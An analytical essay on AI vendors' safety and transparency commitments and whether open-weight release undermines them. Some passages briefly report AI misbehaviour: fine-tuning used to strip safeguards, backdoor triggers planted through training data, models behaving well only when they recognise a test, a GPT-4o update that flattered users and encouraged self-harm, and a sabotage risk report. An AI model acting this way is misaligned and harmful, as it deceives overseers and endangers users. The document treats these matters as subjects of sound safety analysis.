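# Safety and transparency commitments by AI vendors, and their relation to open development

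## What governance, transparency and openness mean for an AI vendor

An AI vendor, or developer, is a company or institute that builds artificial intelligence models and supplies them to others. A model's core is its weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Some vendors sell access to closed-weight models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude, and keep the weights on their own servers. Others, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have released major models as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights.

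Vendors of both kinds promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, to build in safeguards (measures that make harmful use harder, such as training the model to refuse certain requests) and to tell the public what they found. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with guidance from more than 100 experts, reports that twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a vendor's written policy linking dangerous capabilities to the tests, safeguards and release decisions they call for. Most such efforts remain voluntary.

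People disagree about whether a vendor can keep its safety and transparency commitments after publicly releasing its model weights, partly because they often use "governance", "transparency" and "openness" as near-synonyms for responsible conduct. In practice, a vendor can have one without the others.

### Who decides, and who can check

A vendor's governance consists of the people who decide whether to train and release a model, the rule they follow, and whoever can check or overrule them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a guide that the social enterprise Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, the Chinese vendor of the GLM models. According to the guide, governance inside a company usually means risk committees, review boards and lines of internal accountability. The guide also gives an example of a release rule. If the remaining risk is broadly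 acceptable, the vendor publishes the weights. If the risk is tolerable only with precautions, the vendor releases the model in stages or to restricted users. If the model crosses a set red line, the vendor stops the release until it has evaluated the model again.

A rule like this does little if the people who apply it answer only to one another, so its effect depends largely on an outside check. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created one for the United States. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order calls on vendors to give a month of access to advanced models before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. This gives federal agencies some time to examine a model but does not in itself let them stop a release, because the review framework behind the order is voluntary.

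That framework is also secret. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it and described the arrangement as a confidential process that gives the government priority access. This is governance without transparency, because reviewers outside the company now check release decisions but the public cannot read the rule they apply.

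### Disclosure about practice, access to the model

Transparency means that a vendor discloses how it built, tested and released a model, how people use the model, and what went wrong. Openness means access to the model itself. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), by researchers who score vendors on disclosure every year, also treats openness as a property of models and transparency as a property of companies. It calls a model open if its weights are public and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices.

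Meta released Llama 4 openly but with little transparency, publishing the weights without a technical report. Researchers who download the weights can learn a lot about what the model does, but not which risk assessments Meta carried out before release or how its customers use the model. Stanford HAI describes Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba as "quite opaque" despite their open releases. Open developers disclose more on average than closed ones, though two unusually forthcoming companies, IBM and AI21 Labs, raise that average.

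Conversely, a vendor can be transparent about a model without releasing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2025 that their proprietary models were approaching critical risk thresholds. The public learned something important about models it couldn't download, but only from the vendors' own accounts. Readers can compare such a report with the model's behaviour in ordinary use, or with the findings of an external evaluator (a person or body outside the vendor that tests its models or checks its safety claims) if the vendor has given one access, but beyond that they have to trust the vendor.

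### From hosted service to full release

Openness comes in degrees. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, gave the first widely used scale, with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but their risks are harder for the vendor to control. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) builds on this scale and calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. Later lists divide the range more finely, but four forms of release cover most of the cases that matter for safety commitments.

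With a **hosted service**, the vendor runs the model and users send it requests. Some services, such as the image generator Midjourney, take requests only through an app, while others offer an API (an interface that lets other software send requests). Bengio and colleagues list GPT-5 as a model that customers can also fine-tune through the API, which means they can train it further on their own examples while the weights stay with OpenAI. The safety argument for hosting is called structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the idea to Toby Shevlane and describes it as a controlled interface through which the developer can enforce its usage policies, monitor users and revoke their access.

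**Limited access** opens a model only to selected people, such as vetted researchers, auditors or business partners. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, including large technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organisations in June 2026. Solaiman treats the choice of who gets access as separate from the technical form, since a vendor can restrict either a download or a hosted model. Restrictions work much better on a hosted model, because approved users can pass on a downloaded file and the vendor can't see them do it. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

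**Downloadable weights**, such as those of Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, let anyone copy a model and run it on their own machines. The vendor typically withholds the training data and much of the code. Even when the weights are available, few individuals own the hardware needed to run the largest models.

A **fully open release** adds the training data, the training code and the documentation. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI are the usual example. They led the openness index that Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, launched in December 2025. The institute released OLMo 3 with the training data and full details of how it had trained the model to reason.

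A vendor can move a model along this range over time. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, studying possible harms between releases. Z.AI also released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026, citing the model's potential for harmful as well as useful work. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings, followed by wider access and an API. Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. However, Tse and colleagues point out that a vendor can open a closed model at any time but can never close it again.

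### Where "open source" begins

Vendors often call any model with downloadable weights "open source", though software developers have used the term in a stricter sense for decades. Two bodies have tried to define it for AI.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, issued version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use an open source AI system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. The developer must also supply the parameters (the weights and other settings), the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The same conditions apply to anything labelled "open source weights", so a vendor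 cannot meet the standard by publishing weights alone under that label.

The most disputed clause lets a developer withhold training data that it cannot lawfully share, provided it describes that data in detail. Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defends this exception with an example from medicine, in which a hospital could use the description to assemble an equivalent dataset from its own patients. Critics reply that nobody can fully reproduce or audit a system without all of its training data. The Initiative answers that a stricter rule would limit open source AI to a tiny niche of models that developers can train on open data alone.

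The Linux Foundation, which supports many large open source projects, backs a graded scheme instead. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, separate two things that the word "open" runs together. Completeness is how much of the work a developer releases, out of 17 components. Openness is whether each component carries a licence that lets others use it freely. There are three classes:

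- Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and short descriptions of the model and its data (a model card and a data card).
- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, along with the evaluation data, so that outsiders can test the developer's claims about performance.
- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a full research paper and intermediate versions of the weights.

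A restrictive licence on any required component keeps the release out of the class. BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than a thousand researchers built in public, has a licence that forbids harmful uses. Solaiman placed it at the fully open end of her scale, but White and colleagues call it only "source-available" because of that licence, and the Initiative's volunteers thought it would probably pass their test if its makers changed the terms. The open source label requires freedom of use for any purpose, so a clause that a safety-minded developer might add in good faith is enough to disqualify a model.

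Neither scheme is a safety standard, and they differ on which safety-relevant documents a developer must release. A Class III release must include evaluation results and a model card but need not include training code, while the checklist that accompanies the Open Source Initiative's definition requires training code and makes the other two optional. A developer could therefore meet the Initiative's requirements without publishing any safety tests. Class III doesn't guarantee safety tests either, because the evaluation results may concern any property of the model, including accuracy.

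Most models that their makers call open source are only open-weight under either scheme. The Initiative's volunteers passed Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, most of them from research groups, and failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral, all from companies. The Initiative presents these results as a learning exercise and does not certify models. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that promotes good practice in open source, also list IBM's Granite as failing, although Stanford's researchers ranked IBM first for transparency later that year.

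Models usually fail to qualify as open because components are missing or the terms are restrictive. Meta's licence for Llama sets conditions on use, and the company publishes the code for running the models but not for training them. According to the European Open Source AI Index, which rates models on how much their makers release, Meta markets Llama aggressively as open source although little beyond the weights is open. White and colleagues call this practice "openwashing". They also cite a count in which about 65 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, carried no licence, which leaves users without a clear right to use them.

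The *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), from OpenUK, a British industry body for open technology, concludes that the Initiative's stricter definition "did not gain support" and that usage has moved from "open source" to "open weight". The report favours schemes that assess a model component by component. That approach seems more useful for questions of safety, because what an outsider can check depends on which components are available.

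### Four forms of commitment

A commitment is a vendor's public statement that it will or will not do a specific thing. Commitments differ in who can hold the vendor to them.

Vendors may make pledges jointly, as sixteen companies did when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The commitments cover models at or near the highest capability reached so far. No court or regulator can enforce such a pledge, so the pressure to keep it comes from governments, journalists and rival firms. When Google published the documentation for its Gemini 2.5 model late, the consequence was that British lawmakers questioned the company about its public commitments.

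A company safety framework, such as Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, is a vendor's own policy. The company's board and management enforce it and can also rewrite it. Outsiders can check whether the company follows it if the company discloses enough about its conduct.

A code of practice is a text that a public authority oversees and vendors choose to sign. Signatories to the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. Bengio and colleagues class the code as non-binding, but it is backed by the EU AI Act, a statute that the AI Office can enforce against vendors that never signed the code.

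A vendor cannot opt out of a statutory duty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from those that do not. A framework that a vendor first wrote for its own purposes can therefore become legally enforceable in California, even if its wording stays the same.

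### One model in three releases

A vendor can offer the same model as a hosted service, as downloadable weights, or as a fully open release. The choice affects how much an outsider can establish about the model and how much the vendor can still do once people are using it.

| | Hosted service | Downloadable weights | Fully open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What an outsider can verify** | How the service answers the requests the vendor allows. The outsider cannot tell what comes from the model and what from filters around it. | Also how the model behaves without filters, what happens inside it as it works, and how dangerous it becomes after retraining. The origin of its abilities stays unclear. | Also what the training data contained, how the vendor filtered it, and whether the training and test results hold up when others repeat them. |
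| **What the vendor can monitor** | Requests and accounts on its own service | Download counts and altered versions that people post publicly; no private use | The same as with weights alone |
| **What the vendor can correct** | The model and its filters, for all users at once | Only future downloads; users decide whether to adopt a new version | The same, though outsiders can also trace a fault to the data or code and repair it themselves |
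| **What the vendor can withdraw** | A single user's access, or the whole model | The official download; existing copies keep working | The same, and others keep the means to train a similar model |

OpenAI has released both hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and people outside the company found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had had the same fault, OpenAI could only have published a repaired version and asked users to switch. The GPT-4o episode also shows that outsiders can find a serious fault in a hosted model from its answers alone, at least when the fault appears in ordinary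 conversation.

The hosted column describes what a vendor could do, but real vendors fall short of it. Tse and colleagues concede that a company sees only a narrow part of what its customers do with a hosted model, and that customers have used fine-tuning services to override safeguards. A vendor also keeps some influence after it publishes weights. Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub can take a model down, which puts it out of reach of many casual users, though someone determined to find a copy still can.

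The table shows that a vendor loses nearly all of its control when it moves from a hosted service to downloadable weights. A vendor that goes on to a fully open release gives up comparatively little further control and lets outsiders verify a good deal more, though Solaiman warns that malicious users can repurpose training code and other materials for replication. Most open-weight vendors today publish weights but withhold their data and documentation, so they have accepted most of the loss of control while allowing only part of the possible scrutiny.

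The loss matters because companies and researchers have designed many safety measures for a vendor that stands between the user and the model. Tse and colleagues found that many protocols in an earlier framework for frontier models, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, assume that the developer can restrict access, monitor use and roll back a release. For models of intermediate risk, the framework relied on identity checks for users, filters on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where customers deploy the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because, once the weights are out, the risks spread across borders irreversibly and users can remove the safeguards with relative ease. Access to the weights lets outsiders check a vendor's claims about its model,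 but it also removes the controls on which many of the vendor's safety commitments rely.

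## The case that open development is itself a form of safety oversight

Supporters of open development accept that a vendor loses control of a model when it publishes the weights, but they say the vendor arguably shouldn't control who examines the model. The vendor of a hosted model selects its external evaluators, sets the terms of their access and can end that access. Anyone can examine a downloaded model without the vendor's permission, so the public no longer has to rely on the vendor's own claims about its safety.

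Companies hold this view as well as academic groups. Z.AI set out much of the argument in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI.

### From outside testing to shared power

According to Tse and colleagues, outsiders who have a model's weights can check whether it does what its vendor claims, and their red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) can use the same public tools as a real attacker. Suppose a vendor reports that its model won't help anyone write malware. A tester who has the weights can retrain the model on examples of malware and measure how much help it then gives. The vendor can't stop the experiment by closing the tester's account. Other researchers can also repeat it on exactly the same model, whereas a hosted model may have changed by the time the results appear.

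Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the computation inside it. Researchers record the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it processes a text, look for patterns that correspond to a concept, and alter those patterns to see whether the answer changes. A hosted service usually returns only the answer, so some of this research needs direct access to the weights. The research matters for safety because a model that recognises a test might behave well only for that reason, and its answers alone may not reveal this. A closed vendor's staff can do the same research, but outsiders can't repeat it on that model.

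Tse and colleagues note that people who defend computer systems can run an open-weight model on their own infrastructure, adapt it to find vulnerabilities or respond to a break-in, and depend less on a few closed providers. A hospital under attack could analyse its logs without sending patient data to another company. But attackers can adapt the same weights, so defenders benefit overall only if they put the model to use quickly and well.

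Openness could also spread power over AI among more companies, governments and researchers. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, stresses how few countries have the necessary hardware. He cites a count of only 39 countries that host public cloud regions, 30 of them with GPUs, the chips used to train and run large models. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. Most other countries cannot train an advanced model, but they can download one and adapt it to their own languages and institutions.

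One objection is that cheap hosted services will close this gap without anyone releasing weights. The price of running a GPT-3.5-level system fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Gomes replies that a country relying on such services still sends its data through foreign companies and gains no ability to train or align models itself. That is a fair answer, although a country that downloads its models also depends on someone else to train and publish the next one.

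These arguments do not all require public release. A vendor could give a few hundred qualified researchers full access to the weights under contract, which would permit most of the testing and interpretability work. Supporters of openness can object that the vendor would still choose the researchers and could restrict what they publish. Private access is a poor substitute for public release when the aim is defence or the spread of power, because those benefits come from many people running the model for their own purposes. Tse and colleagues themselves say that the benefits of openness do not settle whether a vendor should release any particular frontier model.

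### What weights leave out

Weights contain no readable record of how the vendor produced them, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot reproduce the training from weights alone. This limits which safety claims outsiders can check.

A vendor might say, for example, that it removed material on biological weapons from its training data. An outsider with only the weights can test the model on the subject. If it answers poorly, the material may have been removed, or the outsider may have asked the wrong questions. If it answers well, the filter may have missed some documents, or the model may have combined information from ordinary biology papers. With access to the training data, the outsider could search it for the material directly.

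A model can score well on a safety test because its training data contained the questions, and this is hard to establish from the weights alone. Hidden behaviour is even harder to detect that way. If someone has trained a model to misbehave when it sees a rare phrase, a tester who doesn't know the phrase may never trigger the behaviour, but the examples that taught it might be visible in the training data.

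Even when a developer publishes everything, few outsiders can afford to repeat a large training run, so they need ways to check parts of it. Intermediate versions of the weights help because a researcher can examine what one stage of training changed without paying to repeat the others.

### Apertus 1.5, a fully open example

Apertus is a family of models from ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The first generation, released in September 2025, was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in over 1,000 languages. Version 1.5 followed in October 2026, with models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters that accept images and audio as well as text. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) extends full openness to a model's values, meaning a charter of principles for the models' behaviour. It describes these principles as "published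 documents rather than internal policy".

The release lets outsiders check claims they would otherwise have to take on trust. The developers say they used only openly available data and excluded the pages of website owners who had opted out, even where an earlier crawl had collected them. They publish a list of every training dataset, with versions and licences, so website owners can look for their own pages. They also publish the sets of answers they used to teach the models which replies to prefer, so critics can see the judgements behind a model's tone and refusals.

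The intermediate versions are especially useful. For the smaller model, the team released separate weights after each main stage of post-training, the phase that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In the last stage, the team trained this model to follow the charter, so a researcher can give the same requests to the versions from before and after that stage and measure what the charter training changed. The 70-billion-parameter model did not go through this stage, so a user who has read the charter should not assume that both models received the same training in it. An outsider can discover this difference because the developers published the whole sequence. When a vendor publishes only its principles, readers have to trust that the training followed them.

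The Apertus team did its own safety testing rather than leaving it to the public. Before release, it evaluated the models by hand in nine areas, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive cybersecurity, child sexual abuse and harmful health advice. It also ran standard safety tests and measured how often the models refused harmless requests. Xu and colleagues also treat external evaluation as part of responsible release. Testing before release matters more for Apertus than for a hosted model, because the developers cannot take the weights back if a later test goes badly.

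Apertus shows that public institutions can build a fully open model at this scale, but it is less informative about the most capable systems. Although Xu and colleagues report that their smaller model follows instructions better than every model they compared it with, they say that fully open models are increasingly rare and still trail open-weight ones in capability. The models that outsiders can inspect most thoroughly are therefore seldom the ones with the most dangerous abilities. A commercial vendor that published its data and recipes would also give them to its competitors, which is less of a concern for a university.

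### Liang Wenfeng's reasons for openness

DeepSeek, a commercial vendor, has reportedly gone further and argued for opening even its strongest models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to investors at a closed meeting in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July.

Accounts differ on how firmly Liang committed to keeping DeepSeek's most advanced models open. According to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, a Reuters report that relays the Chinese outlet Yicai, he told investors that DeepSeek was likely to keep them open source. In *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), published by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese portal Phoenix, he says without qualification that the strongest models will be open too, because he sees no benefit in closing them.

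The business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published the circulating text as *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), with a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it and that software had transcribed the recording without separating the speakers. However, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, by 李 and 温 (2026) of China's National Business Daily, reports that an institution that invested in DeepSeek vouched for the content. Liang's support for openness therefore seems well attested, but exactly what he promised is less certain.

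In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek's vision requires openness and that this vision holds its staff together. He expects AI to account for perhaps a tenth of the economy, which he considers far too much for one company to keep. He thinks a company that tried would meet resistance and fail, and that restraint therefore improves DeepSeek's chances of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

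This version of the argument about spreading power depends on a commercial condition. DeepSeek prices its hosted service to recover the cost of the hardware in about ten months. Liang believes other companies running the same weights cannot profitably undercut this price, so openness costs DeepSeek no revenue. 李 and 温 report that he grants openness would hurt a company seeking much larger profits. If rivals learned to run the models more cheaply, or if investors demanded higher margins, DeepSeek would have less reason to keep publishing its weights.

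Liang's policy could still help outside testers. According to *梁文锋：不追求成为下一个字节或腾讯 克制与开源的战略选择* (2026), an article on the portal China.com (中华网), DeepSeek releases the same models it uses internally rather than weaker versions. If so, an outsider who tests the download is testing what the company itself uses.

But Liang did not defend openness as a safety measure. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* observes that the dangers of AGI never came up during the meeting. Any oversight that follows from his policy is a by-product of a business strategy. In December 2026, the Russian newspaper АиФ reported that DeepSeek had qualified the policy by reserving the right to withhold weights it judged too risky.

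### Whether restricting access could backfire

Gomes argues that restricting open weights may itself make AI less safe if there are no "governed alternatives", such as monitored cloud services with subsidised access. He reasons that people who lose access to a model turn to informal channels, foreign cloud companies or vendors outside Western regulation. Authorities then see less of what people are doing, and the risk may not fall in proportion.

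Gomes argues that people evade restrictions, citing a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, in breach of American export controls. He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent of organisations had evidence or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples show that people evade bans, but one concerns hardware and the other workplace rules about public AI services, so neither measures what happens when a vendor or government restricts weights. They also don't show how much activity the bans prevented, which we would need to know before concluding that a ban had made things worse.

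The claim about lost visibility has another problem. Gomes notes that tools such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run downloaded models on ordinary computers, without the monitoring that a cloud service allows. These people are largely invisible even before any restriction. If a restriction pushed them towards a hosted service, at least one company would see more of what they did. Gomes also predicts greater dependence on foreign cloud companies, which would reduce national independence but tend to make use easier to monitor.

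His argument about migration to other vendors is stronger. DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 model in January 2025 despite American limits on chip exports to China. A government that restricts only its own vendors may therefore send users to comparable models from abroad. The argument is weaker when no comparable open model exists, because a restriction could then gain time, though probably only until another vendor catches up.

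Gomes also objects that keeping a model's weights private only partly prevents tampering, or altering a model to weaken its safeguards. He cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of a hosted OpenAI model through its own fine-tuning service, using as few as ten training examples and for less than $0.20. This shows that private weights are not enough, but hosted models still differ from downloaded ones because a hosting company can inspect the training examples people submit and withdraw the altered model.

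Gomes would prefer open weights combined with controls in the chips that run them. One proposal, Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), would put a tamper-resistant enclosure and a rule-checking processor on AI chips. He suggests three initial rules:

- The hardware would keep a signed record of any training run above a set size.
- The most capable models would run only as verified installations that users could not copy without authorisation.
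- Chips would periodically prove that they still complied, and would lose some capability if they failed to do so.

The rule against unauthorised copying fits poorly with open weights. People can freely copy a model that they can freely download, so Gomes's own proposal might end open release in its current form for the strongest models. He also acknowledges that older chips without these controls would stay in use for years, and that the main obstacle is getting manufacturers to adopt the controls.

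Gomes compares restriction without alternatives to restriction with alternatives and to openness with controlled hardware. He leaves out today's arrangement, in which open weights run on ordinary chips. He concedes that monitored, subsidised access would keep more activity where authorities can audit it. His paper gives governments a good reason to offer an alternative when they restrict a model, but it doesn't show that current open releases are safer than restriction.

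### Whether anyone inspects the models

Researchers who are permitted to inspect a model still need the time, money and hardware to do it. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many of them altered versions of others. Researchers can study only a tiny fraction closely, and they have good reasons to choose famous models over obscure ones that a company may be using in a sensitive setting.

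Hardware is an obstacle at the frontier too. Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models, because running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and expertise. The same requirements keep many university groups and charities from examining those models. A criminal organisation or a hostile state may sometimes be better able to retrain an open model than the people who want to check it for the public.

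A supporter can reply that inspection has value even when it is rare. If journalists or regulators suspect a model years later, they can test the exact version that people used, and the vendor cannot stop them. A vendor that knows this has some reason to make its original claims accurate. I find this reply persuasive for widely used models, but it is stronger when someone pays for the inspection.

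### Flaws found after release

Finding a flaw in an open-weight model does not fix the copies that people already have. Tse and colleagues warn that if many products rely on the same few open models, one uncorrected flaw can make all those products fail in the same way.

As a partial remedy, Apertus requires people who download the final models to agree first to an acceptable-use policy, and the team can then reach them with updates. This helps a company that wants a safe model and would otherwise miss the announcement. It does nothing about copies that people get elsewhere, and the licence allows anyone to pass the models on.

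Whether finding a flaw after release helps prevent harm depends on whom the flaw harms. If a model gives bad medical advice, a clinic using it wants the flaw corrected and may be able to correct it without waiting for the vendor. If a model gives useful help with building a weapon, someone who wants that help will keep the faulty version, and can learn from a public report which version to keep. Inspection can prevent that kind of harm only if it happens before the vendor publishes the weights, while the vendor still decides who can inspect the model.

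## The case for closed weights and published safety practice

A vendor that keeps a model's weights private can act on what it learns after release, as OpenAI did when it restored the previous version of GPT-4o. Supporters of closed weights argue that tests before release will always miss something, so the public needs vendors that can monitor, correct and withdraw their models. They also argue that a vendor can honestly promise to do this only while it controls access.

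Some vendors make this argument in their own policies. Magic, a company that builds coding models, says that its refusal training, monitoring and other safeguards generally depend on the company holding its models securely. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and reviews vendors' risk assessments. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies and says that, for all of them, safeguards on a released model work only while the developer keeps possession of the weights.

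The case also depends on disclosure, because a closed vendor withholds the model itself and so owes the public an account of how it tests the model and who decides on its release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish such accounts, but vendors differ widely in how well they do it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first overall and in five of six domains, partly because of its transparency, and OpenAI first in risk assessment. Of the three companies that failed, DeepSeek and Mistral are known for open weights, but xAI mainly sells hosted access, so keeping weights closed evidently doesn't make a vendor careful or forthcoming.

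### The parts of a safety framework

A safety framework starts from a threat model, which describes a plausible way an AI model's abilities could lead to severe harm. METR found that the most common threat models are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. For each one, the vendor sets a **capability threshold**, the level of ability at which the harm becomes realistic enough to warrant new precautions. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause the harm.

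**Evaluation** establishes whether a model has reached a threshold. Testers have to draw out the model's full ability, because it will look safer than it is if they prompt it badly or it refuses to cooperate. They also need to test often enough to notice changes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for vendors, suggests lighter tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles and whenever the vendor gives the model new tools.

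As a model nears a threshold, the framework calls for stronger weight security. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared lists potential thieves, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and the company's employees. Microsoft encrypts the weights of high-risk models and restricts access to them.

**Deployment safeguards** limit what users can do with the finished model. They include trained refusals, identity checks, account monitoring, and fixes when someone bypasses the other measures. Google DeepMind's staff must assemble the evidence for these safeguards into a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must approve the case before release.

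Under a **condition for halting**, a vendor must stop the release, or both the release and further development, if the safeguards aren't good enough. Some vendors have since weakened their pledges to pause. **Internal accountability** means that named people or committees check whether staff follow the framework. **Public reporting** means that the vendor tells outsiders what happened. METR doesn't count reporting as a separate element, but its template commits the vendor to publishing summaries of both the framework and its reports on individual models.

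Frameworks with the same elements can differ greatly in how much they bind the companies that wrote them. Meta promised to prevent theft of its most dangerous category of model as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". xAI's framework lists thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which commits it to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit SaferAI, therefore score twelve frameworks on what they oblige each company to do, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries.

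### One threshold at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (July 2026) describes the company's Preparedness Framework as in place since 2023 and updated in 2025. The framework has two main levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High for biological and chemical weapons if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, and OpenAI measures the help against what that person could have done with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date keeps the threshold from rising each time someone releases a better model.

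The path to a release decision runs as follows:

1. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews and approves the threat model.
2. Staff test the new model and try to bring out its full ability. In an earlier round of tests, OpenAI judged that its deep research model, before the company added safeguards, was on the cusp of helping novices in this way.
3. If the model reaches High, OpenAI must apply suitable security controls during development and put robust safeguards in place before release.
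4. Staff list the plausible ways in which the planned release could lead to severe harm and choose safeguards against each one. For every safeguard they set a method of measurement and a score it has to reach. For a filter, that might be the share of dangerous requests it catches.
5. OpenAI releases the model only if it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Otherwise the release waits.

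OpenAI rates a model Critical if, for example, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. The company then requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

The measurements in the fourth step make the decision less arbitrary, but OpenAI itself still judges whether a test result amounts to meaningful help and whether the remaining risk is small enough.

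A vendor can also give a model only to selected users, rather than releasing it to everyone or withholding it entirely. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI gives its most advanced cybersecurity models to defenders it considers legitimate, including European cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

### Which parts a download ends

Publishing the weights affects some parts of a framework much more than others. The counts below come from METR's comparison.

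| Part of the framework | Frameworks that include it, of 12 | What happens once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability threshold** | 9 | Still applies |
| **Evaluation** | 7 on drawing out full ability, 9 on timing | Still works before release, if testers allow for retraining by users |
| **Weight security** | 11 | Ends on publication |
| **Deployment safeguards** | 12 | Trained refusals go with the model, but users can try to remove them; account monitoring ends for downloaded copies |
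| **Condition for halting** | 9 on release, 8 on development | Can stop a release or further training, but not the use of existing copies |
| **Internal accountability** | 12 | Still applies to the vendor's own decisions |
| **Public reporting** | No separate count | Still applies |

Anthropic's older policy shows how much of a closed vendor's safety plan depends on what the vendor does after release. To deploy a model under its "ASL-3" standard, meant for models with dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had to meet seven criteria. An open-weight vendor could meet some of them, such as mapping likely attacks and hiring people to attempt them. But Anthropic also had to repair a breached safeguard quickly, keep monitoring the system, and reserve any less restricted version for trusted users, none of which a vendor can do for a model file on someone else's computer.

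An open-weight vendor's promise to protect weights from theft makes sense only until it publishes them. Nvidia, for instance, initially restricts access to a model with frontier capabilities to essential staff. METR's template waives strong theft protection for a model weaker than one people can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The same reasoning limits the case for closed weights, because keeping one company's weights closed offers much less protection if a competitor publishes an equally capable model. Google DeepMind recommends very strict security for models that could automate AI research, but emphasises that the whole field would have to adopt it.

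Open-weight models can still have a safety framework. Meta's framework based security for moderate-risk models on the release strategy and limited access to high-risk models to a core research team. OpenAI ran Preparedness experiments on its open-weight gpt-oss models, and METR reviewed the method. But in both cases the vendor had to settle the important questions before releasing the weights. A vendor that keeps its weights closed can release a model with more doubt about its safety, provided it monitors the model closely and acts on what it finds.

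### What system cards and risk reports reveal

A system card describes a particular model, usually covering the tests the vendor ran, the results and the safeguards it added. OpenAI publishes one with each major release. A risk report is broader and makes a case for how much danger a company's models and working practices pose overall.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considered misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developers' intentions. It concluded that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report in October 2025, together with an internal review and one by METR.

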